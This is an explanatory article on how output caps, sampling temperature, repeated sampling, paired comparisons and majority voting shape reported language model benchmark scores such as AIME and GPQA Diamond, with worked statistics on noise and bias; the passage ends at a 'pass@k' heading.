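# How output-length caps and repeated sampling change reported language model benchmark scores

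## How a benchmark score is produced

A language model is a computer program that continues text, so when given a question, it writes a reply. Researchers and companies compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An evaluator gives the model each question, marks the replies and publishes the percentage that were right. Reports on new models often cite AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

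A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test conditions. Whoever runs the test decides how to word the prompt, how long a reply the model may write, how many times to ask each question and how to combine the answers into one number. A tight length limit can lower the score, while asking each question more times makes the score vary less from one run of the test to the next.

### From prompt to mark

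For example, the first problem of AIME 2025 is to find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70.

The evaluator first puts the problem in a prompt, the text that the model receives. In *AIME*, a leaderboard run by the evaluation company Vals AI, the prompt is the problem preceded by one instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. A program later uses the box to find the answer.

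Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 words. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has used a limit of 16,384 tokens, enough for roughly 10,000 to 13,000 words of ordinary prose.

The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The prompt and everything written so far are the input for the next step, so an early draw can change all the text that follows. In one reply to the base problem, the model may go straight to the factoring above, while in another it may try bases one by one and miss 49.

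Evaluators can adjust how random the draw is. The *temperature*, T, sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. *Top-p* removes unlikely tokens from the draw by keeping only the most probable ones, in order, until their probabilities add up to p. In Google Cloud's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps the first two and drops the third.

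A *random seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator used in sampling. In principle, the same seed and settings reproduce the same reply, but Google Cloud promises only a best effort and warns that some variation remains even at temperature 0. Some models do not let users choose the temperature. One of Anthropic's models requires a temperature of 1.0, according to AWS's specification sheet for it, *Claude Fable 5*. Evaluators therefore mostly accept the randomness and account for it in their measurements.

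The reply ends when the model produces a marker that means it has finished, or when the reply reaches the *output cap*, the largest number of tokens the model may generate for one answer, including its reasoning. The software cuts the reply off at the cap, even in mid-sentence, which is called *truncation*.

A program then looks for the box and compares its contents with the answer key. A reply with 70 in the box earns one point, and any other reply earns none. A truncated reply usually has no box, so it scores zero even if the model had already worked out that b + 7 must be 28 or 56 and had only simple arithmetic left.

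Marking can also go wrong, and on a small test a few errors can noticeably change the score. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on newly released mathematics competitions, uses a parser to convert typeset answers into algebraic expressions and check whether they equal the key. A second language model judges the same answers, and the researchers inspect every case where it disagrees with the parser. They also flag suspiciously short replies as possible truncations. If one model produces many of them, the researchers may run it again through a different provider, because the first one probably caps the length of replies, which can happen even when the evaluator sets no cap.

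### The output cap, the context window and reasoning effort

People easily confuse the output cap with the *context window* and *reasoning effort*, which also affect length. The context window is the total amount of text a model can handle at once, including both prompt and reply. It is a property of the model that an evaluator cannot enlarge. Reasoning effort is a setting, with values such as low, medium and high, that guides how much the model reasons before it answers but sets no fixed limit.

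According to AWS, Claude Fable 5 has a context window of 1 million tokens, a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and an adjustable effort level. An evaluator who capped its answers at 16,384 tokens would allow about an eighth of its maximum output and less than 2% of its context window. A test can therefore leave little room for long answers even when the model has a large context window.

Lower effort and a lower cap both save tokens. At lower effort, a model tends to settle on an answer sooner, and it still gives one. A lower cap makes the software cut the reply off earlier, but does not by itself make the model work faster. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a technical reference for programmers, the cap is an absolute maximum that includes thinking tokens, and the model may stop well before reaching it.

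Evaluators can find out which replies the cap affected. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a reply that ended naturally, one that hit the output cap and one that filled the context window. Evaluators can count these codes at no extra cost to get the *truncation rate*, the share of answers in an evaluation that were cut off.

The cap matters most for *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. A model that answers directly might solve the base problem in half a page, but a reasoning model will often write out one approach, check it, drop it, try another and then verify the result. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens.

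Vals AI tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. With thinking on, the model used about 17,700 tokens per question and got 95.4% right. With thinking off, it used about 1,300 tokens and got 76.9% right. A cap of 16,384 tokens would affect almost none of the answers given with thinking off, but it would certainly cut off some of those given with thinking on, whose average length already exceeds the cap. Reasoning models also differ in how many tokens they use. In the same table, GPT-5 averaged about 10,200 tokens per question and the small open model GPT OSS 20B about 37,300, so the same cap restricts some models more than others.

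OpenAI says in its developer guide that reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. It warns that a reply can reach the cap before any visible answer appears, and advises developers who are new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens, about 1.5 times 16,384. This advice is for general use, and competition mathematics is among the more demanding uses.

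### AIME and GPQA Diamond

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a three-hour, 15-question contest that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two exam papers a year, so one year's benchmark has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that solves 24 problems in one run scores 80.0%, and the next possible score is 83.3%, for solving 25. According to Vals AI, the median student has historically solved four to six of the 15 questions on a paper.

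AIME's whole-number answers are easy to mark by program, and a blind guess has about one chance in a thousand of being right. GPQA Diamond instead has 198 natural science questions with four answer choices each, so a question is worth about 0.5 points and guessing alone yields 25%. The questions come from GPQA, a larger set by David Rein and colleagues. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates reach 65% on GPQA, while skilled non-experts reach 34% even with web access. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains that the Diamond subset holds questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right.

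Leading models now score near the top of both tests. GPT-5.2 has the best result in Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, at 99.0%, and Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI no longer runs either benchmark on new models. Researchers still use both widely to compare smaller models and training methods, where scores have room to differ. In May 2026, for instance, the scores of four small models in *Mathematics on AIME 26*, from the benchmark aggregator Wizwand, ranged from 50.3% to 89.1%.

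### Runs, samples and avg@k

Because the draws are random, the same model can solve the base problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators respond by asking each question several times. One answer to one question is a *sample*. One pass through all the questions, with one answer to each, is a *run*. If a benchmark has N questions and the model answers each of them k times, then

avg@k = (total number of correct answers) / (N × k).

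A model that gets the base problem right in three samples out of four earns 0.75 for it, and the score is the mean of these fractions over all the questions. This mean estimates how often a single answer from the model is correct, so many papers label it pass@1 even when it is computed from many samples.

Evaluators choose different values of k. Balunovic and colleagues take four samples per question, which makes 120 answers for AIME 2025. Their score of 95.0% for GPT-5 corresponds to 114 correct answers. Vals AI uses eight runs on 60 problems from two years, or 480 answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, asks most models each GPQA Diamond question 16 times, for 3,168 answers. More samples give a finer scale, since one answer changes the score by 0.8 points when there are 120 answers and by 3.3 points when there are 30. However, the 120 AIME answers still cover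 only 30 problems.

### Noise and bias

A score can miss the right value in two ways. A noisy score scatters around the right value, too high on one occasion and too low on the next. A biased score is off in one direction however often the evaluator repeats the test. In symbols,

measured score = right value + bias + noise.

Averaging over more samples shrinks the part of the noise that comes from the random draws. It leaves the bias exactly as it was.

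Truncation biases a benchmark score if the aim is to measure how many problems a model can solve when it is free to finish. Suppose a model would get 80% right with ample room, and a cap cuts off 10% of its answers, all of which would have been correct. Its expected score under the cap is 70%. One run might give 67% and another 73%. The average of a thousand runs would be very close to 70%, which looks precise but is still 10 points too low.

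Formatting errors lowered some models' scores on Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond test, which gives no points for an answer that departs from the required form, the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter. Over 16 runs, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Repeating the test made these averages stable, but they are still not a fair measure of what the models know about science.

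Bias can also raise a score. Balunovic and colleagues compared results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. After allowing for how human contestants did in each year, they found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected. They attributed this to training data that included the older problems. Repeated runs do not remove this bias, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it every time.

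How the k samples are combined can also change the score. A majority vote grades only the most common answer, while pass@k gives credit if any answer is right. Unlike avg@k, neither measures single-answer accuracy. Publishing only the best of several runs biases the score upwards, because it favours lucky draws.

The right value for a setting depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so two careful evaluators can choose different values. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because people often publish scores without stating the prompt and temperature.

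## Statistical theory: how much noise repeated sampling removes

Asking each question more times makes a score steadier, but each extra round of answers helps less than the one before, and the noise from the choice of questions remains. A short formula separates this noise from the noise that repetition removes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the formula to language model testing from the wider literature on experiments, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured its terms on many benchmarks and models.

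### The variance of a score

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and each sampled answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The variance of a single score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the model answers correctly half the time, and zero when it always or never does. If the evaluator averages the scores of k independent samples, the variance of that average is p(1 − p)/k.

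A test has N such questions, and its score is the mean of their N averages. The average sampling variance for a single draw, S, is the mean of p(1 − p) over the questions. The random draws give the score a variance of S/(N × k), and the sampling noise is the square root of that variance.

The choice of questions adds noise of its own. The MAA could have set 30 other problems of the same kind, and a model that finds some problems easier than others would have scored differently on them. Write Q for the variance of p from question to question, across the large pool that the test could have drawn from. The mean of p over N randomly chosen questions has a variance of Q/N, and the square root of this is the question noise. By the law of total variance, a standard theorem, the two variances add:

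variance of the score = Q/N + S/(N × k).

The number of samples, k, appears only in the second term. Doubling k halves that term and leaves Q/N alone, whereas doubling the number of questions halves both. (Wang's names for question noise and sampling noise are data noise and prediction noise.)

### Thirty problems and 198 questions

A model that always solves a third of the problems, solves another third half the time and never solves the rest has an expected score of 50%. Only the problems it solves half the time contribute to S, which is 0.25/3, or 1/12. The value of p is 0.5 above the mean for a third of the problems and 0.5 below it for another third, so Q is (0.25 + 0.25)/3, or 1/6.

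In one run of 30 problems, the sampling noise is √(1/12 ÷ 30), or 5.3 percentage points, and the question noise is √(1/6 ÷ 30), or 7.5 points. Their variances add, so the total noise is √(0.25 ÷ 30), or 9.1 points. The table gives the same calculation for more samples and for a test as long as GPQA Diamond.

| Questions | Samples per question | Sampling noise | Question noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
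| 30 | 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 4 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 30 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 198 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 198 | 10 | 0.65 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On the 30 problems, going from one sample to four lowers the total by 1.2 points. Going from four to 64 costs 16 times as much and lowers it by another 0.4. A single run of the longer test, with 198 answers, has less than half the total noise of the short test with 1,920 answers. (On a four-choice test a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so fewer questions may have a p of zero. The example keeps the same mix so that only the number of questions changes.)

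The sampling noise in this invented case is close to a real measurement. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) estimated p for every AIME 2024 problem from 1,024 samples of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. It found that an average over 32 samples per problem would still have a 95% error bar of ±1.85 points, which implies sampling noise of about 5.3 points in one run.

### Which error bar fits which claim

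Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of the usual 95% confidence interval. For 30 problems with 64 samples each, the half-width is 1.3 points from sampling noise alone and 14.7 points in total. Either can be correct, depending on the claim.

When a claim is about the exact questions in a benchmark, its error bar should include only sampling noise. Such a claim might be that a model does better on the AIME 2025 problems at one temperature than at another, or that a published score on them is reproducible under the same settings. Wang's examples are a driving theory test, where the questions are public and learning them is the goal, and a famous open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one.

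The total is the right error bar for a claim about ability on questions like these, such as "this model is better at competition mathematics". Wang illustrates the difference with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. Neither score has any sampling noise, so B is certainly better on this test. But the number a model gets right would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B would do better on a new set.

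In *New Report* (February 2026), researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called these two targets *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. They tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the most common calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of N, gave a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that was much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the 198 questions even when there is only weak evidence that they differ in general.

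Treating all N × k answers as independent, as though 30 problems with 64 samples each were 1,920 problems, gives the wrong interval for both targets. In the worked example, this yields a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too large for the exact 30 problems (0.7) and far too small for problems like them (7.5). Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of the same mistake on 99 programming problems with five runs each. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems tested.

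An evaluator needs estimates of S and Q to compute the right intervals, and estimating them requires at least two samples per question. If a model gets a share r of its k samples right on a question, the average of r(1 − r) × k/(k − 1) over the questions estimates S. The variance of r across questions overstates Q because each r contains sampling noise, so the evaluator subtracts S/k from it. Wang tested this correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five samples per question. Without the correction, estimates of the question variance in a comparison of two models were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

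Some evaluators estimate sampling noise more crudely, from the standard deviation of the scores of a few complete runs. This method ignores the results on individual questions. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the crude estimate was about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate.

### The ceiling on what repetition can buy

When every answer is scored as right or wrong, Q + S equals m(1 − m), where m is the expected score. The total noise of a single run therefore depends only on the score and the number of questions. Two models with the same score can have different values of Q and S, and repeated sampling reduces only the noise from S.

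Miller's example has the reverse of the split above. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Q is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Compared with one sample, two samples then remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. No number of samples can remove more than two thirds. The NIST researchers found that the split also differed between real tests. Their models scored roughly 83% on average on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each question more consistently on the tables than on the fallacies, but their success varied more from question to question.

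Zhou and colleagues express the limit as a *variance ceiling*, the variance of a single run divided by the variance that would remain after unlimited repetition:

variance ceiling = 1 + S/Q.

Repeated sampling can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1.5 in the worked example and 3 in Miller's. Because the width of an error bar is proportional to the square root of the variance, repetition can narrow the bar by at most 18% in the first case and 42% in the second.

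To measure the ceiling, Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and submitted each program to the site's official judge. They ran each problem five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 judged answers. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34, ranging from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the error bar by 14% for the median model and by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Repetition could remove little noise because the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

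These values come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in repeated-sampling work. A higher temperature usually makes answers more varied, which raises S and therefore the ceiling. A test with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling.

Miller advises against removing noise by lowering the temperature until the model gives the same answer every time. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so every p becomes either 0 or 1. S falls from 1/6 to zero, but Q rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. The expected score may also change, in which case the evaluator is measuring something different. If the values of p are instead spread evenly from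 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 66.7% to 75%.

For multiple-choice tests where the model answers immediately, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. This gives p directly, with no sampling noise. The method does not work for reasoning models, because their final answer depends on a long chain of randomly sampled tokens.

### How many repeats are worth paying for

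For a fixed number of answers, adding new questions reduces total noise more than repeating the same ones. In the worked example, 120 answers give a total noise of 7.9 points on 30 problems with four samples each, and 4.6 points on 120 problems with one sample each. The reason to repeat questions is that good new ones are hard to produce, because someone has to write them, check them and keep them out of training data.

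Zhou and colleagues therefore put a price on both. Let each question cost c and each answer cost a, so that a test costs N(c + k × a). With a fixed budget, N is proportional to 1/(c + k × a), and the variance of the score is proportional to (Q + S/k)(c + k × a). Multiplying this out leaves two terms that change with k: Q × k × a, which grows with more repeats, and S × c/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the best number of repeats:

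k* = √((S/Q) × (c/a)).

With a ratio S/Q of 0.28, calculated from their median values, repetition is worthwhile once a question costs more than about 3.5 answers, and five repeats are best when it costs about 88. The exact number of repeats has little effect on the interval's width. Five are too many if a question costs a tenth as much, which makes the interval 9% wider than with the best choice, and too few if it costs ten times as much, which makes the interval only 1.3% wider. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat on their benchmark is to make it possible to estimate S and Q, and that two or three runs are enough for this.

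AIME does not fit the cost model neatly, because the number of AIME 2025 problems is fixed. However, an evaluator can add another year's exam, as Vals AI does. In the worked example, the total noise is 5.4 points with 60 problems and eight samples each. With 30 problems and 16 samples each, which is the same 480 answers, it is 7.6 points.

An evaluator who has to keep the same questions can still reduce sampling noise by giving some questions more samples than others. Equal repetition wastes answers on problems that the model always or never solves. If the evaluator knew in advance which ten problems in the worked example were uncertain, nearly all the samples could go to those ten, cutting the sampling variance by up to two thirds. Shen and colleagues developed a practical version that gives every question a few samples, estimates from these which questions are uncertain, and sends more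 of the remaining samples to those. The final score still weights all questions equally. In simulations based on 107 combinations of models and tests, this reduced the sampling variance by 13% on average with a budget of eight samples per question and by 34% with 64. Knowing p exactly would have reduced it by about 60%. Reallocating samples does not reduce question noise, so it helps mostly with claims about the exact questions and with comparisons between models.

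### Comparing two models on the same questions

Even when repeated sampling can remove little of the noise in one model's score, it may still be useful for deciding which of two models is better. If the models answered different sets of questions, the variances of their scores would add, and the difference would be noisier than either score. Models usually answer the same questions, though, so the evaluator can make a paired comparison by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and averaging the differences.

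For models A and B with k samples each, the variance of the average difference is

(Q_A + Q_B − 2C)/N + (S_A + S_B)/(N × k).

C is the covariance between the models' values of p, which is large when the same questions are easy or hard for both models. It reduces the question noise, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores and changes the difference between them little. The two models' random draws are independent of each other, so pairing does not change the second term.

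Model A is the model from the worked example, with ten problems of each kind. Model B is the same except that it always solves two of the problems that A solves half the time. B's expected lead over A on the 30 problems is one problem, or 3.3 percentage points. The table shows the noise in that lead, in percentage points.

| Noise in the difference between A and B | 1 sample per question | 64 samples per question |
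|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Question noise, unpaired | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Question noise, paired | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Total, unpaired | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| Total, paired | 7.4 | 2.4 |

Without pairing, 64 samples barely help, because most of the noise is question noise. Pairing removes most of the question noise and leaves sampling noise as the larger part, so the same 64 samples cut the total standard error by two thirds. Even unlimited sampling would reduce the variance of the unpaired difference by a factor of only about 1.4, compared with more than 10 for the paired difference. In a single run, a lead of 3.3 points cannot be distinguished from noise. After 64 samples, the lead exceeds the 95% error bar for these exact problems (1.7 points) but not the one for similar problems (4.8 points).

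Zhou and colleagues' low ceilings are therefore compatible with Wang's main result. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that sampling noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons. Pairing cancels much of the question noise in the difference between two models' scores, but Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to a single model's score, where none of that noise cancels.

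Both patterns appear in the data accompanying Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026). For a single model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the total standard error is 2.2 points and the question noise alone is 1.8. For a paired difference, the total is 1.9 points and the question noise only 0.22. Repeated sampling can therefore reduce the variance of a single score by a factor of at most about 1.5, which is within the range that Zhou and colleagues measured, and that of a paired difference by at most about 75. Question noise this low would be expected when the models are closely related, such as successive versions from one training run. Pairing helps less when the models differ more in which questions are hard for them.

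Wang's example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what each method contributes for typical pairs of models that score around 50%.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over samples | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over samples | 1–2% | 2–4% |

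Pairing or averaging alone lowers the detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang contrasts this with Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which gives unpaired intervals of around 7 points for such tests. By that method, two models must differ by about 10 points for the gap to be convincing, and many gaps in the report are smaller.

On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that sampling noise dominated paired comparisons at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise dominated at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. Pairing has limits on a small test. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models using paired comparisons on 99 problems at a temperature of 0.3, and still could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models.

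Miller calculated the smallest gap between two models that a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, can detect. The calculation assumes a question variance of 1/9 for the paired difference and a sampling variance of 1/6 for each model. For an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the 5% significance level, the gap must be at least 13.2 points with one sample per question and 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited sampling would lower this minimum only to about 6.6 points. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' values of p, but that correlation gives 1/12, for which the detectable gaps are 12.9 points with one sample and 6.8 points with ten.) With a question variance of 1/9 and no sampling noise, an evaluator needs about 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points.

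A paired comparison requires both models' results on each question, which many published reports omit. Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the two percentages. With one sample per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. For scores near 50%, this is about 9 percentage points on 30 problems and 3.6 points on 198.

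Comparing more models creates more chances of finding a false difference. Six models form 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models by fitting one statistical model to all the scores. After applying the method to six open models on 1,497 shared questions, Mandujano Reyes argues that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

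### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that questions are drawn independently from the pool. Questions that share a source break this assumption, since a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each school mathematics template, with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten, with the same mix of difficulty. Taking more samples, or adding more variants of the same ten templates, would do little to reduce this extra noise.

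The formula also assumes that repeated samples of the same question are independent. This assumption can fail if, for example, a provider changes its software between runs and raises or lowers many scores at once. Averaging then removes less noise than the formula predicts. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that a statistical model allowing for extra variation between repeated runs fitted AIME 2025 results markedly better than one without it.

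Calculating a 95% interval from a standard error relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve, and 30 problems are not many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that such intervals are suitable for tests with thousands of questions but not for small specialised ones, where they usually understate the uncertainty. For example, a model that solves all 30 problems in every run has an estimated standard error of zero, but this does not show that it would solve every problem of that kind.

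### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the prompt, the marking method and all other settings stay the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for some of these choices. The variance due to prompt wording shrinks only when the evaluator averages over several wordings, and the variance due to the judge, a language model that marks the answers, shrinks only with several judges. Neither depends on the number of questions or samples.

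More data can therefore make the reported error bars less trustworthy. Messing showed this with 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Language model judges scored the same contests under different prompts. Intervals based on a single judge and prompt should have contained the average result over all judges and prompts 95% of the time. Their coverage was reasonable with 100 contests but only 78% with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed while staying centred on the result from that one judge and prompt.

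The effect of these choices varies greatly between tests. On a safety benchmark where language models act as judges, Messing attributed 44% of the variance in the average score to the choice of judge and 17% to judges disagreeing about particular items. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt for less than 3%. AIME and GPQA Diamond also have answer keys. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like GPQA Diamond. It can have a large effect in tests where a model acts as an agent, and the software that operates the agent matters even more.

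Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. Its published error bars reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they clearly separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of operating software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

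A small change in a prompt can matter when it affects the length or form of the answers. One of Messing's five MMLU prompts left out the instruction to reply with a letter, and many replies were cut off as a result. Messing excluded that prompt from the main analysis, but counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from under 3% to 70%.

These error bars also do not include the bias from an output cap, and a cap can narrow them. In the worked example, if a cap cut off every attempt at the ten uncertain problems, the expected score would fall from 50% to 33% and the sampling noise would fall to zero.

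## Different scores computed from the same repeated samples

Suppose a model answers three problems eight times each and gets the first right all eight times, the second five times and the third once. That makes 14 correct answers out of 24, so its average score, avg@8, is 58.3%. An evaluator can compute four other scores from the same 24 answers.

| Score | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
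| avg@8 | 58.3% | How often is a single answer correct? |
| Majority vote | 66.7% | How often is the most common of eight answers correct? |
| pass@8 | 100% | How often is at least one of eight answers correct? |
| All eight correct | 33.3% | How often does the model succeed every time? |
| Best single run | 66.7% or 100% | How well did the luckiest run go? |

The majority-vote score is correct only if at least two of the seven wrong answers to the third problem are the same. If all seven differed, the eight answers would tie with one vote each. Breaking the tie at random would earn an eighth of a point on average, for a score of 70.8%.

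Different scores require different information about the samples. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calculates the average, pass@k and the all-correct score from the number of correct answers to each question. A majority vote also depends on what the wrong answers were, and the best run's score depends on which answers came from the same run. Here, the best run scores 100% if the only correct answer to the third problem came from one of the five runs that also solved the second, and 66.7% otherwise.

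### Averaging

If each sample is correct with probability p, the expected number of correct answers in k samples is k × p, so the expected average score is p for any k. Averaging 64 samples instead of using one reduces the noise in the score but doesn't change its expected value.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 512 answers to each AIME 2025 problem from a small reasoning model, then repeatedly drew k answers per problem from this pool and averaged their scores. Averages based on 16 answers per problem varied by several percentage points, while those based on 128 clustered tightly around the same mean.

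The expected value of avg@k does not depend on k, so evaluators can choose k to suit the size of the test. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025), for example, reports avg@8 on AIME and a single answer per question on larger sets such as MATH500. If all other settings match, a reader can compare one group's avg@8 with another's avg@64, although the avg@8 score is noisier.

### When a majority vote helps and when it hurts

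*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting over several chains of reasoning to improve a model's answers, and results improved for all four models in the study. A majority-vote score measures a system that generates k answers for every one it returns, which takes about k times the compute of generating a single answer.

The effect is easiest to calculate when there are only two possible answers and k is odd. The chance that the vote is correct is the sum, over every j from (k + 1)/2 to k, of

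C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from k. If p is 0.6, three votes are correct 64.8% of the time, nine votes 73.3% and 65 votes about 95%. If p is 0.4, the same numbers of votes give 35.2%, 26.7% and about 5%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves: when independent voters are each right more than half the time, a larger jury is more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 1.

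*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured both effects by having the model GPT-OSS-120B make the same pass-or-fail judgements nine times. On the 80% of items that it usually judged correctly, seven votes were right 99.6% of the time. On the other 20%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three and 2.4% with seven. (The study sorted the items using the same nine judgements, which exaggerates the contrast. With nine votes, the second group scores zero by definition.)

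Most tests mix questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong, so the majority-vote score can rise and then fall as votes are added, as *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found. Suppose each sampled answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct on 70% of the questions and a 0.4 chance on the rest. The expected score is 75.0% with one vote, 78.9% with five and 77.9% with nine, and it approaches 70% as the number of votes grows.

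When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one wins a majority vote if it appears more often than any other single answer. Wrong answers to an AIME problem can be spread over hundreds of whole numbers, so a correct answer that appears in 30% of the samples may win easily. But it loses if a tempting mistake produces the same wrong number in 40% of them. GPQA Diamond has only three wrong choices per question, so wrong answers are more likely to match.

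In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question from two small models without reasoning training. Voting lowered the expected score on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but the overall scores rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even when voting lowers the score on most questions, because a question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60. Strong agreement among the samples did not reliably indicate a correct answer. On the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

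Voting can also hide the effect of an output cap. Bahuguna discards replies without a readable answer before counting the votes, which made little difference there because more than 98% of the replies had one. But if a cap cuts off four of eight replies and three of the remaining four are correct, the model scores 0.375 on the question under avg@8 and 1 under a majority vote. If the correct solutions are the long ones, though, the cap removes their votes and a short wrong answer can win.

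### pass@k

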